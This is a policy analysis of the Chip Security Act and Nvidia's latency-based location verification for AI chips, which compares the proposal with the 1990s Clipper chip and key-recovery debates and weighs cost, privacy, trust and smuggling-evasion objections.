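No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server within 5 milliseconds of the server's request, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur cannot be in China, because even Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island, is about 1,900 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting its secret key.

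Network delays make the method imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country the chip is in, but the method cannot show who is using it. A chip in Malaysia would pass the check even if its operator had illegally handed it to a Chinese company in the same city.

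The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington research group, estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. It expects the scheme to need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. These costs are small compared with the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case alone.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said Nvidia's staff had told him the opposite in technical discussions, though never in writing. Its *Media Monitor* (2026) adds that in December 2025 Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres.

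Nvidia has since made the industry's objection harder to defend. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States that mostly rent out AI chips, known as neoclouds, to use the tool against smuggling. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delay, and already covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia didn't say when the requirement would start. It also announced a compliance chief who will report to Jensen Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Three days later Huang told senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In May 2025 he had seen no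 evidence of this.

### Nvidia's argument from Clipper

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA opposes hardware that would let someone disable its chips remotely. The company says that researchers found fundamental flaws in the Clipper chip, that key escrow created central weaknesses for adversaries to exploit, and that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence. It concludes that kill switches would repeat the mistake.

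Most of this history is accurate. The statement says Clipper's flaws could let malicious parties tamper with the system, which only loosely fits Blaze's attack, since the chip's own user did the tampering and the police were the victim. More importantly, the statement never mentions location verification or the Chip Security Act. It argues against kill switches and secret access, and applies to a location check only if the check is a form of either.

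The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply from an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that it is neither. It gives three differences from Clipper:

- A location check needs only a software update, whereas Clipper needed new hardware.
- The software cannot read the data on a chip or see what the chip is computing.
- Companies would run the process openly, whereas Clipper was a secret government programme.

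The second difference is the strongest. Clipper was designed to give a third party access to the content of private calls, while a signed reply to a ping contains no customer data. The other two are weaker when the comparison covers the rest of the 1990s. Lotus gave the NSA its 24 bits entirely in software. Under the key-recovery offer, private companies would have held the keys under published rules, and the 1997 paper still objected. Even Clipper was a public programme, though its cipher was secret.

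The group also overstates the bill when it writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June clause says that nothing in the Act may be construed to direct Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The clause does not ban such mechanisms, and the next lines preserve any other enforcement powers Commerce has.

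The group also quotes Nvidia selectively. Nvidia wrote that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", and the group leaves out "optional". A location check that the law requires before export would not be optional, though an exporter could choose an audit instead.

### Testing the objections to key recovery

**Secret access.** One objection to key recovery was that officials wanted it to work without the user's knowledge. That objection mostly does not apply to chips, because a data centre's operator can see pings arrive on its own network and refuse to answer them. Official surveillance could still be a concern. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that companies would keep the location data unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But both texts let Commerce keep a record of each covered product's location and current user,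 and the June text lets it demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, guards or distributes the chips. A complete record would show how much computing power each foreign customer has and where. This would reveal far less than the contents of the customer's messages, but an allied government might still not want Washington to have it.

**Central points of failure.** How much this objection matters depends on what a thief could do with the central secret.

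| Feature | What a thief would steal | What the thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper | Both agencies' key halves and the common key | Decrypt calls from every chip |
| Lotus Notes abroad | The NSA's private key | Cut every message's protection from 64 bits to 40 |
| Location check | Chips' signing keys, or the records of results | Fake some chips' locations, or learn where chips are |
| Remote kill switch | The key that authorises shutdown | Turn off data centres |

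Stolen location records would be useful for burglary or a military strike, so they need protection, but a thief could not use them to read a customer's data or stop its work. Nvidia's warning is right about the kill switch, because AI chips run hospital equipment and financial systems, and one stolen key could disable many of them on the same day. The key that Nvidia uses to approve its firmware is a central secret of this kind even without the Act.

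The objection that built-in features lose foreign buyers' trust applies to location checks, because buyers react to what they suspect as well as to what a feature does. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 over possible tracking functions, even though Nvidia denied having any backdoors and no law required tracking. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that China condemned the three bills in July. However, China's objections are weak evidence of how other customers will behave, since the bill is meant to keep chips out of China. An honest cloud company in Malaysia loses little if someone confirms that its chips are there, whereas a Swedish member of parliament using Lotus Notes had more to lose because the feature was meant to make that member's own email readable.

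Supporters argue that verification could even increase trust and sales, since Washington could allow more exports to countries where it now fears smuggling. Both texts call for Commerce to recommend such flexibility to Congress. The Act would thus impose a definite duty in return for only a recommendation, a weaker deal than vendors got in 1996, when they could export 56-bit products before they had to deliver the recovery feature.

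Encryption products with key recovery had no chance in the market while hundreds of foreign products, which the rule did not reach, came without it. AI chip customers who dislike location checks have far fewer alternatives, because Huawei cannot meet existing demand. Transformer reports that the industry still fears a tracking mandate could push foreign buyers towards Huawei. That objection will become stronger if Chinese output grows, and the June text includes a waiver for that possibility.

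Blaze's attack raises a difficulty that neither supporters nor opponents of the bill address. He showed that a device's owner may have the best reason to defeat a feature inside it. A smuggler can defeat a location check without forging anything, by disconnecting the chip from the internet. The trade associations point out that many legitimate data centres are also cut off from outside networks, so a chip's failure to respond would not by itself prove smuggling, and officials would have to fall back on audits.

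A Clipper chip would not decrypt a call that arrived without a valid packet, but an AI chip with only a location check would go on working in China. Nvidia and Commerce would learn from the missing reply which buyer to investigate and which to refuse next time. This can deter a cloud company that needs more chips, but it does little against a shell company that disappears after one shipment. The Act covers chips already abroad only when they change hands or cross a border again, so it would do little about those that smugglers have already delivered.

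These gaps create a reason to ask for stronger features later. Something similar happened with encryption in September 1997, less than a year after key recovery became a condition of some exports. The House Intelligence Committee approved a bill, never enacted, that would have required encryption products sold inside the United States to allow police access. The 2025 text of the Chip Security Act included early planning for a comparable step, ordering the study of workload verification and of ways to alter smuggled chips.

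Workload verification would revive the objection about secret access, depending on how much it revealed. Even a rough measure of when and how a company trains its models could be useful to a competitor. A remote kill switch would fully revive the objections about central failure and foreign trust, because a foreign hospital or ministry would rely on hardware that the US government, or a thief with the right key, could turn off.
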